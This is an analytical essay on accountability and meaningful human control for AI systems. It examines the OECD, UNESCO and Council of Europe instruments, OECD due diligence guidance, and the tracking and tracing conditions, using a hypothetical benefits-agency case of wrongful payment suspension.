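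Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, sort 74 types of requirement in different countries' AI rules by the OECD principle they match. When they followed the OECD and moved risk-related requirements to accountability, its share of the requirements in those rules rose to 32 per cent, although the laws themselves had not changed. Much of what now counts as accountability is therefore work that people do before anything goes wrong.

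Two of the smaller changes may have weakened the text. The change from "outcomes" to "outputs" could narrow the duty to make results analysable, because the output at the agency is a flag, while the outcome includes the stopped payments and the unpaid rent. The difference is probably slight, since the records must still cover decisions during operation, including the caseworker's confirmation. The change from "determination" to "agency and oversight" could matter more, because "determination" suggests that a person decides, whereas someone can oversee a process without deciding anything.

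### Accountability, responsibility and liability

The OECD's online commentary *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* explains why the principle has this name. The terms accountability, responsibility and liability are closely related, and their meanings vary between cultures and languages. In the commentary, liability generally means the adverse legal consequences of what someone did or failed to do. Responsibility can involve moral expectations, and it can also mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome.

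Accountability is an expectation, set out for example in a code of conduct, that guides what people do and allows them to explain their reasons. After a bad outcome, it also means acting to get a better one in future. For AI, it means that people are expected to make sure their systems work properly and to show that they do, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing an audit where one is justified.

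The OECD avoids much of the philosophical dispute by using the word "accountability". Matthias argued that people are not responsible for what they cannot control, but a developer can document its training data and explain its tests without controlling, or even knowing about, any particular flag. Responsibility in the causal sense would have been less useful, because the developer, the director and the caseworker all helped to cause the wrongful suspension.

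But the commentary requires less than Bovens does, because it leaves out possible consequences for the actor. A company could satisfy it by explaining its mistake and repairing its software, without compensating anybody. The OECD's 2024 review is a little stricter. It says actors should "be held responsible" for the proper functioning of their systems, but it does not specify by whom.

### The benefits agency under the Principles

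The Recommendation deals with the responsibility gap mainly by giving people duties before any harm occurs, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call active responsibility. These duties fall on every AI actor but not on the system, because people must account for it. Nobody at the agency could therefore satisfy principle 1.5 by blaming the algorithm.

If everyone had followed the principle, the claimant might never have lost her payments. The developer would have tested how the software treats people with irregular earnings and told the agency what it found. The agency would have compared the number of flags with its staff's working hours before it bought the system, and again once it was running. Each omission gives the claimant something specific to complain about, even though nobody could have predicted her case.

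Now suppose she wants someone to pay the late fees on her rent. The developer blames the agency for giving its caseworkers too little time, and the agency replies that the developer never tested the software on people who change jobs. Both complaints may be justified. Under 1.5(a), the developer and the agency are each accountable according to their roles, but nothing in the Recommendation would help a court divide the cost between them or decide whether the caseworker should bear any of it.

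This is close to the abundance of responsibility that Kiener describes. The principle can narrow the active responsibility gap a lot. It can also narrow the two accountability gaps somewhat, because people who keep records can better explain what they did. It does little about the culpability gap. If everyone had taken every appropriate step and the claimant had still lost her income, the Recommendation would not imply that anyone was to blame, and she would have to seek compensation under national law.

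### Do the qualifiers weaken the duty?

Almost every duty in these clauses comes with a qualifier such as "as appropriate" or "appropriate to the context". The obvious objection is that these qualifiers let people excuse themselves, because no authority can enforce the Recommendation against a company, so in practice the company is the first to judge what is appropriate for it. The developer could argue that explaining individual scores is beyond the state of the art, and the agency could argue that a five-minute check suits a busy office. The "state of the art" qualifier is especially problematic because it requires the least explanation for the systems that are hardest to understand, which are the ones that led Matthias to see a gap.

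*Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's policy website, defends the flexible approach on the grounds that governments can adapt non-binding principles to their countries' cultures and economies at a manageable pace. The history of the text gives this some support. Clause 1.5(a) hardly changed in 2024, although chatbots and image generators had spread around the world since 2019. A detailed rule from 2019 about which records to keep would probably have needed rewriting. The qualifiers can also make a duty stricter over time, because a developer that ignores better methods falls behind the state of the art.

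The objection is stronger against the lack of enforcement than against the wording. The clauses are vague, but they are clear enough to find the agency at fault. The agency didn't need advanced technology to multiply 1,000 flags by 20 minutes, and a check that is impossible to carry out is not appropriate in any context. The claimant's difficulty is that nobody has the authority to apply the principle on her behalf, and more precise wording in a non-binding text would not give anyone that authority.

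### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. Like the OECD AI Principles, the Recommendation is not binding, but it is firmer in that it addresses responsibility and liability directly. Both "should always ultimately be attributable to AI actors" according to their roles. States should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity, and should not give AI systems legal personality. Where necessary, they should also introduce or clarify liability rules.

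This comes close to demanding that there be no responsibility gaps. That demand is easier to meet for legal responsibility than for moral responsibility, because a legislature can make a company pay for harm regardless of fault but cannot make a blameless person blameworthy.

UNESCO's text is also more specific about human decisions. A human should have the final say where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. Such a review would have helped the claimant more than anything in principle 1.5, as long as the reviewer had more than five minutes to spend on the case.

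The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. Article 9 requires each party to have measures to ensure that people are accountable and responsible when AI systems harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty's *Explanatory Report* (Council of Europe, 2024) interprets this as a need for clear lines of responsibility and for the ability to trace decisions back to specific people or organisations. The measures may include civil and criminal liability, but each country chooses its own.

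The Convention covers public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf, so it would apply to the benefits agency if its country were a party. For other private companies, a party can either apply the Convention's rules or take other suitable measures. The EU has declared that it will apply the rules through its AI Act.

Article 14 requires measures to give affected people enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", so the agency would not be exempt just because a caseworker had clicked the button. But the article concerns violations of human rights, and the claimant might have to argue that a wrongful suspension of benefits is one. It also requires remedies only to the extent that a country's international obligations already do. The Convention does not cover national defence, so it would not apply to Sparrow's robot bomber.

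When the first countries signed, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported criticism that the treaty lacks enforcement mechanisms and creates loopholes. Although the treaty is binding, its principles are deliberately general and leave most of the details open. The Explanatory Report justifies this much as the OECD's defenders do, on the grounds that general principles can apply flexibly as circumstances change.

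The Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind anyone yet. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, joining the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and others, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government page, shows only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe requires five for the treaty to enter into force, including at least three by its member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

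## How the OECD asks companies to carry out the principle

The accountability principle leaves companies to work out what they should do in practice. To help them, the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. The OECD uses "due diligence" to mean a company's continuing effort to find, prevent and remedy the harm its business does to other people. In business, the term is often used more narrowly for the checks a buyer makes before taking over a company, to protect itself from a bad purchase. Under the OECD's meaning, the company that made the benefits software would have to consider how a wrong flag affects a claimant, as well as how a scandal would affect its own sales.

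The guidance builds on the AI Principles and on the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, an older set of standards for international business that governments last revised in 2023. It covers companies that supply data, hardware or money for AI, companies that develop and operate AI systems, and companies in any industry that use them. The OECD calls this last group "users", while the EU AI Act calls them "deployers". A bank that finances an AI start-up has duties under the guidance, although it might not count as an AI actor under the Principles.

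### The six measures

The guidance has six measures, which companies should carry out at the same time and keep repeating.

The OECD asks companies to adopt policies on responsible conduct and put people in charge of them. It suggests that senior managers oversee the process and that sales teams have incentives to follow the policies. A salesperson whose bonus depends only on the number of contracts has little reason to ask how many caseworkers the agency employs.

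The company should also look for possible harms and deal with the most significant ones first, based on how likely and how grave each harm is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it. The OECD's example of a widespread harm is a biased system that leads a government to cancel thousands of families' welfare payments. Developers should also review how people will use and oversee a system's output. For the benefits software, this means asking about staff numbers before the sale, while changes are still possible.

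The third measure is to stop, prevent or reduce the harm. Among other things, the OECD suggests limiting how many outputs a system can produce in an hour. The OECD has misuse in mind, but a limit would also help the agency, because caseworkers would have time to check every flag if the software sent no more than 240 a day. The OECD also recommends that companies write a response plan before they release a system. The plan can set out what would trigger a correction, who is on the response team and which decisions each member can make. A good plan would therefore specify who is in charge of the override mechanism in principle 1.4(b).

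The company should then check whether its measures work and tell people what it has done. The software company might ask the agency how many suspensions it had reversed on appeal, and publish the figure. The claimant should get the information relevant to her, but companies can protect commercial secrets. This company might well regard the reasons for her score as a secret.

The last measure is remediation, which aims to put people in the position they would be in if the harm had never happened. The claimant would get her missed payments and be reimbursed for the late fees on her rent. The OECD also lists apologies and steps to prevent the same harm from happening again, such as switching the system off. This goes further than the OECD's commentary on principle 1.5.

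The OECD calls due diligence a standard of improvement rather than perfection, and does not expect companies to solve every problem at once. What a company should do depends on its size, its resources, the severity of the harm and the company's involvement in it.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

When the software company and the agency blame each other, the business-conduct standards are more useful than Principle 1.5, which does not help much. Under the standards, what a company is expected to do depends on how it was involved in the harm.

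| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has happened |
| Contributing | The company's activities produce the harm in combination with those of others, or lead, help or encourage another organisation to cause it | Stop contributing, remedy its contribution, and use its influence to reduce the remaining harm |
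| Directly linked | Another organisation causes the harm, and a business relationship connects it with the company's operations, products or services | Use its influence to get the other organisation to prevent, reduce or remedy the harm |

The OECD calls this influence "leverage". A company has leverage if it can change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. For example, it can put conditions in a contract, offer training or warn that it may end the relationship. A company with too little leverage should look for ways to get more, perhaps by acting with other customers.

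A company that is only directly linked to a harm does not have to provide a remedy, though it may help with one. In its commentary on the Guidelines, the OECD (2023) explains that responsibility should not shift from the organisation that caused a harm to its business partners. It also counts a company as contributing to a harm only if its contribution is substantial. This is much narrower than Kiener's view that a minor contributor may have to answer for the whole harm.

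The guidance illustrates the difference with a company that sells software for monitoring workers. The software flags fatigue, aggression and negative remarks about the employer. One customer uses it to help identify and dismiss people who are organising a union. This customer had already been reported to have been fined for union busting and for monitoring workers without their consent. According to the OECD, the seller contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the software lacked adequate safeguards, and the customer's record made harm even more likely.

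An academic institution then gets the same software for a study of productivity but also uses it to monitor its own staff without their consent. The OECD says that the seller did not substantially facilitate this, because the institution's reported use was unlikely to cause harm and there were no signs that it was a risky customer. So whether a seller contributed to a harm depends partly on what it could have foreseen, much as moral responsibility does under the knowledge condition.

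The OECD's example of a direct link is a company that develops a system to detect skin cancer. It buys its training images from a firm whose workers label graphic pictures all day without psychological support, and many report that this has harmed their mental health. The developer did not cause or contribute to this harm. But if it keeps buying from the firm without addressing the problem, it may over time come to contribute to the harm.

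### What each organisation would owe the claimant

Suppose the software company built its product by adapting a general-purpose model that a much larger company licenses to thousands of businesses. The larger company is the model developer and the software company is the vendor.

The agency caused the wrongful suspension by stopping the payments and setting a workload that made a proper check impossible. Under the OECD's standards, it would have to stop suspending people based on unchecked flags and would owe the claimant the withheld payments and compensation for the late fees.

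The Guidelines are for multinational enterprises, including state-owned ones, but a government department that pays benefits hardly seems to be one. The agency's duties are therefore really those that a multinational contractor would have if it ran the scheme for the government. This does not excuse the vendor, because the commentary counts state bodies among a company's business relationships.

The vendor's responsibility depends on what it knew. It sold the software for this purpose and knew that one flag in ten would be wrong. If it also saw the agency's staffing plan, it could foresee that caseworkers would confirm flags without checking them properly, and it therefore contributed to the harm. It would then have to improve the software, pay part of the cost of putting things right and press the agency to change its procedures.

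But if the agency promised 20 minutes for each flag and then cut its staff after the sale, the vendor would look more like the company that supplied the academic institution, and it might be only directly linked to the harm. It would still have to press the agency to change, but it would not owe the claimant anything. A good argument against this conclusion is that the vendor never tested the software on people who change jobs. The OECD says that unaddressed risks in a product's design are often what connects a company to later harm, and the vendor was responsible for finding this one.

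The model developer is probably directly linked to the suspension without having caused or contributed to it. Business relationships extend beyond immediate customers, so the developer cannot ignore the agency just because the two never dealt with each other. But no company can investigate thousands of customers equally closely, and the OECD lets companies concentrate on the areas where serious harm is most likely, which should include welfare decisions. The developer could require vendors to test for errors that affect particular groups, and it could restrict access to the model if a vendor refused.

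The model developer would have much less leverage if the vendor had downloaded the model and were running it on its own computers. The OECD recognises that a company's influence can shrink after a sale, and says this makes precautions before the sale more important. Cutting a customer off is a last resort in any case. If the developer withdrew its model overnight, the agency might be unable to pay people entitled to benefits.

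Suppose the late fees come to €300. If the agency caused the harm and the vendor contributed to it, both should help to compensate the claimant, but the OECD provides no formula for dividing the amount. The vendor is also the first to judge its own involvement, and it has an obvious reason to call itself directly linked, because it would then owe nothing. BIAC (2022), which represents business at the OECD, complained during the revision of the Guidelines that nobody had specified how the three categories would apply to technology. The scenarios in the 2026 guidance help with this in clear cases, but a vendor that knew only some of the facts would still have trouble classifying itself.

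Under the framework, a company that causes harm should remedy it even if the company was not at fault, which is a clear advantage over the philosophical accounts of blame. If a multinational ran Porter's care home, it would owe the injured resident a remedy even though nobody had been careless. A remedy does not close the culpability gap, but it matters a great deal to the person who was hurt. The framework also puts these duties on organisations, so the caseworker would not have to pay any of the €300.

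### Complaints to National Contact Points

The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD treats it as separate from legal liability. Some laws now draw on the same standards, but the Guidelines' own enforcement is limited to complaints to a National Contact Point, an office that a participating government runs to promote the Guidelines and help resolve disputes about them. Anyone can file a complaint in a country where the company is based or operates. The office can offer mediation, and it issues a final statement when the case ends, sometimes with recommendations.

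A National Contact Point is fairly close to the forum in Bovens's account of accountability. It can ask a company to explain itself and can publish an opinion, but it cannot order compensation, and mediation requires the company's consent. The main consequence a company faces is bad publicity.

At least one complaint has concerned AI in the OECD's broad sense, which includes systems that recommend content. Rohingya refugees complained to the Irish contact point about Facebook's part in the violence against them in Myanmar in 2017. UUSC (2022), a human rights organisation that supports them, says that Facebook hosted advertisements and accounts belonging to the Burmese military, and that its algorithm spread the military's hate speech more widely. In the OECD's terms, the refugees' best argument is that Facebook contributed to harm that the military caused.

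The refugees asked for $1 million for educational programmes, according to Global Witness' *Facebook expected to respond to Rohingya complaint at the OECD*. OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, explains that the refugees hoped mediation would help children who could not wait for a long lawsuit, and would allow remedies that courts often cannot provide. But the Irish office transferred the case in June 2022 to its American counterpart, which it decided should lead, and the complaint was still under consideration that September.

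A recent Australian case, which was not about harm from AI, shows how hard it can be even to reach mediation. A man in the Philippines complained in October 2025 that three Australian companies were involved in his unfair dismissal. Two of them replied that they had only used his services through a labour-hire arrangement. In the Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2026), the examiner found that each company could nonetheless be directly linked to some of the alleged harm.

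The examiner rejected the complaint anyway. The man had taken the matter to at least 14 other bodies, some of them better placed to deal with it, and his allegations were broad and kept changing. This preliminary stage took eight months. The statement does not name the companies. That is fair to businesses that nobody has found at fault, but it also means they faced little risk of bad publicity.

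The claimant could complain about the vendor if it is a multinational, but probably not about the agency. If she was also appealing against the suspension in court, the contact point could still take her case, though it might decide it had little to add.

### The dispute over the guidance

*The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the OECD's policy website, describes the guidance as the first of its kind with international agreement and government backing. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU support it. The guidance shows companies which parts of other frameworks match each of its six measures, so a company that already follows the EU AI Act, for example, does not have to start again. The OECD also argues that companies with a reputation for responsible AI will attract customers and investors.

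That last argument works better for some people than for others. A bank choosing between two vendors may well prefer the one it trusts. In the claimant's case, the vendor's customer is the benefits agency, which may care more about the price, and she cannot take her claim to a different agency.

OECD Watch took part in the consultations and was disappointed with the result. It objects that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms that AI can do to people and the environment. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD, makes a similar criticism in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. To keep the guidance from going out of date, the OECD left the list of harms open. This is reasonable for harms that nobody has thought of yet, but it is a weak reason for saying little about familiar ones, such as those caused by Robodebt,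 which ended years before the OECD wrote the guidance.

OECD Watch also says that the guidance fails to address governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI. For example, the OECD uses cancelled welfare payments to illustrate a serious harm, but its recommendations are for the companies that supply the government, not the benefits agency that cancels the payments.

Even so, OECD Watch recommends that campaigners use the guidance in complaints. It values the guidance's emphasis on consulting people affected by AI, and it thinks the six measures cover things many other standards leave out. The OECD likewise says other frameworks deal less fully with consultation and remedies.

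### The Hiroshima reporting framework

A contact point usually gets involved after someone complains, while the Hiroshima Process reporting framework is meant to make companies' practices visible before that. The G7, whose code of conduct for developers of advanced AI has 11 actions, asked the OECD to develop the framework. The OECD launched it in February 2025, and taking part is voluntary. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) describes version 2.0, which followed in late May 2026.

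Organisations report on seven themes:

- how they identify and evaluate risks
- how they manage risks and keep information secure
- what they publish about their systems
- who is in charge, and how they handle incidents
- how they help people recognise AI-generated content
- their research and investment
- their work to advance human and global interests

Many of these topics overlap with the six measures. A major change in version 2.0 is that several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one describes carrying it out. The OECD also simplified the form to attract smaller companies and businesses from more parts of the AI industry.

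Between June and September 2026, the OECD received 31 reports from organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI systems, compared with 25 that it published in the whole of 2025. Participation seems to be growing, but 31 is still very few given how many organisations build or use AI. The OECD will use the reports it receives by 15 January 2027 in a longer analysis.

The reports show how participants describe their own risk management. They cannot show how common good practice is, because organisations choose whether to take part, and those with the weakest procedures have the least reason to volunteer. Readers also learn little from a ticked box about how well a practice is carried out. The vendor could truthfully report that it tests its software for errors before every sale, although its tests never included people who change jobs. Readers also would not learn from its report that the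 agency's caseworkers had less than five minutes for each flag, which the vendor might not know.

Still, self-reporting has some value for accountability. If many developers report that they can explain individual scores, the vendor can less easily claim that this is beyond the state of the art. Other people can also check the claims in a public report. If the vendor had reported testing for errors affecting people with irregular earnings, a journalist or a contact point could ask to see the results.

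## What makes human control meaningful

The vendor could truthfully report that a person reviews every flag, because each caseworker looks at a hundred a day. Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons asked for "meaningful" human control to rule out token reviews like this. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave an influential account of what that word requires. It proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, to guide the design of a system and the organisation around it.

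### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account begins with an older question about what kind of control makes people responsible for ordinary actions. It builds on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Some philosophers think instead that people are responsible only if their choices can escape the influence of genes, upbringing and circumstances. Machines have no such power, so on this view perhaps nobody is responsible for a decision that a person hands to a machine.

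In 1998 the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action if the process that led to it has two features:

- It is moderately responsive to reasons. In a fairly wide range of situations it would recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and it would at least sometimes lead the person to act on them.
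- It is the person's own. The person sees that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for this, and has good evidence for both beliefs.

Someone with severe agoraphobia may know they should go out and help an injured person in the street, yet be unable to leave the house. They lack guidance control because their decision does not respond to a reason they accept. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but also lacks guidance control because the process by which they decide is not their own. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result because they chose that method.

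Guidance control depends on the process that actually led to the action, so Jones in Frankfurt's example can have it even though he could not have done otherwise.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about what happens in one person's mind, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to the machines people act through. On their account, the process that stops a claimant's payments at the benefits agency includes the software, the caseworker, the screen she reads and the workload her manager set.

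### The tracking condition

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. It must do this "demonstrably and verifiably", however many devices separate people from the result.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Federer win match point in the Wimbledon final, but rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's match. Federer then wins this year too. The viewer's belief that he won this year is true and well founded, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore requires that, to count as knowledge, a belief must be one that would change if the facts were different.

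For the benefits software, the main fact is whether a claimant is being overpaid. Tracking it means that:

- if a claimant were being overpaid, the system would flag her
- if she were not being overpaid, the system would not flag her.

The software flagged the claimant who changed jobs twice, even though she was entitled to every payment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar fault in an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so the classifier had learned to detect snow and would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

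Tracking does not have to be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. But if caseworkers confirmed every flag, about 100 people a day would lose money they were entitled to, which is hard to call reasonable.

A person can make up for weak software because the condition applies to the whole process. A caseworker with 20 minutes could phone the claimant's employer, learn about the change of job and reject the flag. The outcome would then depend on whether the claimant was entitled to the money, whereas it depends mostly on the score when the caseworker has 4.8 minutes.

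The process must also respond to moral reasons. Suppose officials decided that nobody facing eviction should lose benefits without a warning. If the agency had no way to add this rule, the process would fail to track their reason even if it identified every overpayment correctly.

A system can be under meaningful human control even if the reasons it responds to are bad ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say the weapon is under her control because it responds to her reasons. They regard meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for using a system acceptably. By the same logic, a system could track very well the reasons of a director who wanted to cut spending and did not care who lost out.

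### The tracing condition

The tracing condition is based on the requirement that the process be the person's own. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

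Philosophers use the idea of tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even though he could not control the car properly at the time. His responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with several people. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will allow the right action in an emergency. If the pilot skips the check, responsibility for a crash can trace back to that omission. If the pilot could not have found the fault, responsibility may trace back to the engineers or inspectors. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible.

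For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for it. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the army's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because of poor training. They conclude that nobody in this example meets the condition, which arguably leaves a responsibility gap.

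The agency's case differs from the commanders' because the director could easily have worked out that her staff had too little time, whereas the commanders lacked the training to understand the weapon. Although she and the developer both relied on the caseworkers' checks, she was in a position to understand the effects. The wrongful suspension therefore traces back to her, and the agency's main failure is in tracking.

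### Buttons and absent operators

A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every decision but may not control any of them. The person would press the button whatever the facts were, so the results do not track the facts. If nobody has explained what the system does or how often it goes wrong, the results do not trace back to that person either. A caseworker who confirms every flag to get through the day is in nearly the same position, although she knows the error rate.

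Conversely, a system without an operator might satisfy both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can control an autonomous weapon without anyone approving each attack, because they will use it only where it behaves as they intend. They agree that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that the existing procedures are enough. A general would have to judge whether the weapon could obey the law in a particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether anyone could switch it off in time. Procedures can require a general to understand all this, but they cannot guarantee that the general does.

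A civilian system that passes is easier to imagine. Suppose a pension office automatically stops payments when the civil registry records a death. Apart from rare clerical errors, the result depends on the right fact, which is whether the pensioner has died. The official who approved the arrangement knows about these errors, has set up a way to restart payments the same day, and accepts that she must answer to any living pensioner whose money stops. Although nobody approves the individual decisions, this office has more meaningful control than the benefits agency does with its ten caseworkers.

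### What the agency would have to change

To satisfy the tracking condition, the agency would have to make suspensions depend on whether people were really overpaid. It could limit the number of flags or hire more caseworkers, so that staff had time to check every flag. The developer could also test the software on people who change jobs, and correct it.

Another option is to change the conditions in which the system works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control if it had a separate lane. Similarly, the agency could exclude people with irregular earnings from the automated process and review their claims as it did before.

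The agency may already satisfy the tracing condition, but only because the director could have worked out something she did not. It would be safer for a named official to actually know the error rate, the workload and the groups the software often gets wrong, and to accept before the launch that she will have to answer for the results. The caseworkers should also be able to see why the software flagged a file. Otherwise they cannot tell whether they are able to judge it.

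### Putting the conditions into practice

An instruction to "respond to the relevant moral reasons" is hard for an engineer to apply. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) therefore propose four properties that are more practical. The team includes van den Hoven as well as engineers, computer scientists and designers.

| Property | What it requires | The problem at the agency |
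|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Designers define where the system can work and where it ought to be used, and keep it within those limits | Nobody asked whether the software should judge people with irregular earnings |
| Compatible representations | People and software have compatible models of the task and of each other's limits | The caseworker may take a high score as proof of overpayment, when it only means that the file resembles old cases |
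| Ability and authority | People have the skills, time and power to do what they are responsible for | The caseworker may reject any flag but has time to check only about a quarter of them |
| Links to human decisions | People know their responsibility when they make a decision, and others can later identify the decisions behind a result | A log of clicks would show what the caseworker did but not who set her workload |

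The first property adapts the car industry's term "operational design domain", which means the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend it to cover what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it.

Under the property of ability and authority, a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. This property is especially useful at the agency, where each caseworker has authority over 100 flags a day but can properly check only 24. It would be unfair to hold a caseworker responsible for not checking the other 76. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the similar example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations.

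Their requirement for links is stricter than the original tracing condition, as they acknowledge. The original condition is met if some person has the right understanding. They also want people to be able to start from any result and readily find the human decisions that led to it, which requires records much like those in the OECD's principle 1.5(b).

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the properties through discussion and illustrated them with two scenarios, one about an automated car and one about hiring software. They did not test whether systems with these properties cause less harm. They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and they do not specify how much of each is enough.

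*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) derives nine principles from a review of work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare. It also provides a general map of the people who can influence a system, arranged by their distance from it. Users and remote supervisors are closest, designers and those who train the users are further away, and regulators and society are the most distant. To apply the framework, an organisation identifies the parts of its system, works out who can influence them from nearby and from a distance, and then examines tracing and tracking.

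Much of what Calvert adds concerns systems already in use. Users can gain control by learning from experience, and designers or regulators can change the system when they see its results. The agency should therefore report every suspension that a court reverses to someone who can change the software or the workload. Calvert also adds redundancy to the original theory, recommending a backup in case the main form of control fails. For example, the agency could wait two weeks before stopping a payment to give the claimant time to object.

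### Whose reasons should count?

The people involved with a system often want different things from it. In a benefits agency, the director wants fewer overpayments, the caseworker wants to get her files right, and the claimant wants to pay her rent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the relevant reasons can come from operators, designers, lawmakers or others, and they acknowledge that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant.

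Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the word "reason" is also ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, such as a belief that it will rain and a desire to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Someone who takes an umbrella to work on a dry day has a motivating reason but no normative reason.

Several writers on meaningful human control say that systems should respond to people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because guidance control depends on normative reasons. A drug addict, for example, has a very strong motive for taking the drug but lacks the ability to respond to good reasons for stopping.

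Veluwenkamp's reading works well for the agency. The system should respond to whether the claimant is entitled to her money, which the law largely settles, so nobody has to choose between the director's wishes and the caseworker's. The reading also avoids the odd result that a callous director's system could pass the tracking test. In other cases people will disagree about what the normative reasons are, and a definition of control cannot resolve that disagreement.

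Some defenders of the account had used tracking to help identify who is responsible, but this reading makes that difficult. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are the same for everyone. The claimant's entitlement to her money would then be a reason for the director, the caseworker and the developer alike, so the system's response to it would not show which of them was in control.

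Veluwenkamp sees three ways for defenders to respond. They could reject these moral theories, though many people accept them. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility on which the account rests. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which Veluwenkamp prefers. This seems the best of the three, since tracking can still test whether the system behaves as it should.

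### Does tracing only find someone to blame?

If responsibility depends on tracing alone, an organisation might satisfy the tracing condition by choosing a scapegoat in advance. The agency could appoint a responsibility officer, send her on a course and have her sign a statement that she understands the software and expects to answer for it. She would meet the condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word it, even if she had no power to hire staff or switch off the software.

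Proponents of the tracing condition write that it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. A researcher in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* likewise says that the aim is to give developers and users enough knowledge, time and responsibility. But the 2018 definition of tracing requires only understanding, not the power to prevent bad outcomes. The property of ability and authority adds this missing requirement, so anyone who adopts the tracing condition should adopt that property as well.

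Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, thinks the debate focuses too much on blame. Khomkhunsorn argues that partial or indirect control is enough to make someone blameworthy, so there is no culpability gap. Khomkhunsorn considers it more urgent that people who rely on AI may stop seeing its results as their own, and would use the tracing condition to restore this sense of ownership before harm occurs. That could help with the director, who has the power to change things. But a caseworker who felt fully responsible for every flag would have no more time to check them, and would probably feel worse.

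Gong (2025) instead proposes that when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should go mainly to people who voluntarily did something that made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally from it. This rule fits a company that profits from selling self-driving cars, but it fits the benefits agency less well because the director was trying to save public money and may have gained nothing herself.

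### Can anyone measure it?

A system must respond to reasons in a way people can verify, so it matters whether tracking and tracing can be measured. Calvert describes an earlier method for automated driving that estimates how much control each person involved can exert and combines the estimates into a tracing score. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to measure, because people have to define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system.

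The agency could measure some of this fairly easily, though. It could take the files of people who are entitled to their benefits, add a change of job that does not affect their entitlement, and see whether their scores rise. If the scores rise, the software is responding to an irrelevant change. The agency could also give a random sample of flags the full 20-minute check and compare the results with the caseworkers' quick decisions.

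These tests would measure how often the process goes wrong, but what failure rate is acceptable is a moral question, which a single score could obscure. If good marks for the director's training offset bad marks for the caseworkers' workload, the agency might get a respectable total even though its staff had no time to check the flags.

### Responsibility gaps or control gaps?

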